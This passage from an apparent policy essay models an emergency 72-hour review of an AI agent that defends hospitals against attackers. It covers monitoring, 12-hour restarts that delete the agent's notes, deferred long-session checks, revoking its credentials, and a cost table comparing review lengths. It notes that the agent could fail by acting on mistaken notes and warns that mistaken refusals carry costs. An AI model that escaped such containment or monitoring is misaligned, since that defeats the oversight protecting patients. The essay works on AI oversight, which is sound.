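Three days is too short to check whether the agent goes wrong in sessions that last several days, perhaps because it acts on its own mistaken notes. The reader defers this check to day 7. Until then, the hospitals restart the agent and delete its notes every 12 hours.

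By the end of day 7, the agent has made about 177,000 changes, almost nine times as many as in the main test. If the monitors have seen no failures, the failure rate is probably below one in 59,000, at least for failures they would notice. If they have seen about 27, the agent is failing at the highest rate consistent with the tests, and the reader must decide whether the backups have contained the damage. If the results of the long sessions are still missing, the restarts continue and the agent is not allowed to take on new kinds of work.

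The permission ends on day 30. The hospitals delete the agent's accounts, change every password it handled and publish the results. An extension needs a new request and a new decision, and by then the developer has had a month to complete an ordinary review. But even the FDA has trouble getting deferred work finished. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the agency approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

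### Whether three days are worth the wait

The hospitals could instead start the agent at once, or hold out for a 28-day review. To compare these choices, suppose that a shutdown lasts ten days, and count the damage in hospital-days, so that one shutdown costs ten. The expected cost of a choice is roughly

(1 − *p*) × *b* × *d* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*.

Here *p* is the chance that the agent has a serious fault, *b* is the number of hospital-days a sound agent would save for each day it starts earlier, *d* is the length of the review in days, *c* is the chance that the review catches the fault, and *L* is the damage if the review misses it.

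Suppose the attackers shut down one hospital every two days and a sound agent would prevent this, so *b* is 5. The agent has a 10% chance of a serious fault, which would shut down all 40 hospitals, so *L* is 400. A three-day review catches the fault 60% of the time and a 28-day review 80%. The expected harm from waiting three days is then 0.9 × 5 × 3 = 13.5, and the expected harm from faults the review misses is 0.1 × 0.4 × 400 = 16, for a total of about 30.

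| Assumption | Start at once | 72-hour review | 28-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | **30** | 134 |
| Attackers shut down a hospital every day | **40** | 43 | 260 |
| Chance of a serious fault is 2% | **8** | 18 | 139 |
| A released model can do 80% of the work meanwhile | 40 | **19** | 33 |
| A fault costs 10,000 hospital-days | 1,000 | 414 | **326** |

Each choice is best under some assumptions. The last row might describe a fault that lets the criminals steal the agent and use it to shut down 1,000 hospitals. In that case even a month's wait is worthwhile, and the developer should keep the agent on its own well-guarded computers whatever the hospitals decide.

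With the other figures unchanged, starting at once is better only if the chance of a serious fault is below about 6%. Nobody can know that about an untested agent, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that developers can be surprised even after testing. The speed of the attack is easier to observe, and a three-day review stops being worthwhile if the criminals shut down more than about one hospital every 27 hours.

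The table leaves out mistaken refusals, which can change whether the 72-hour review is better than starting at once. If the reader wrongly refuses one sound agent in ten, and the hospitals lose 30 days of help each time, the expected loss from the review rises from about 30 to 43, slightly more than from starting at once. Refusing whenever in doubt is therefore not cautious. Letting the developer return within a day with a correction or a narrower request avoids much of this loss.

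A developer who wants a quick approval can nearly always find figures that justify one. The hospitals and the reader should each write down their estimates in the first four hours, before either sees a test result. If the two sets lead to different choices, they know which number to argue about and still have almost three days to investigate it.
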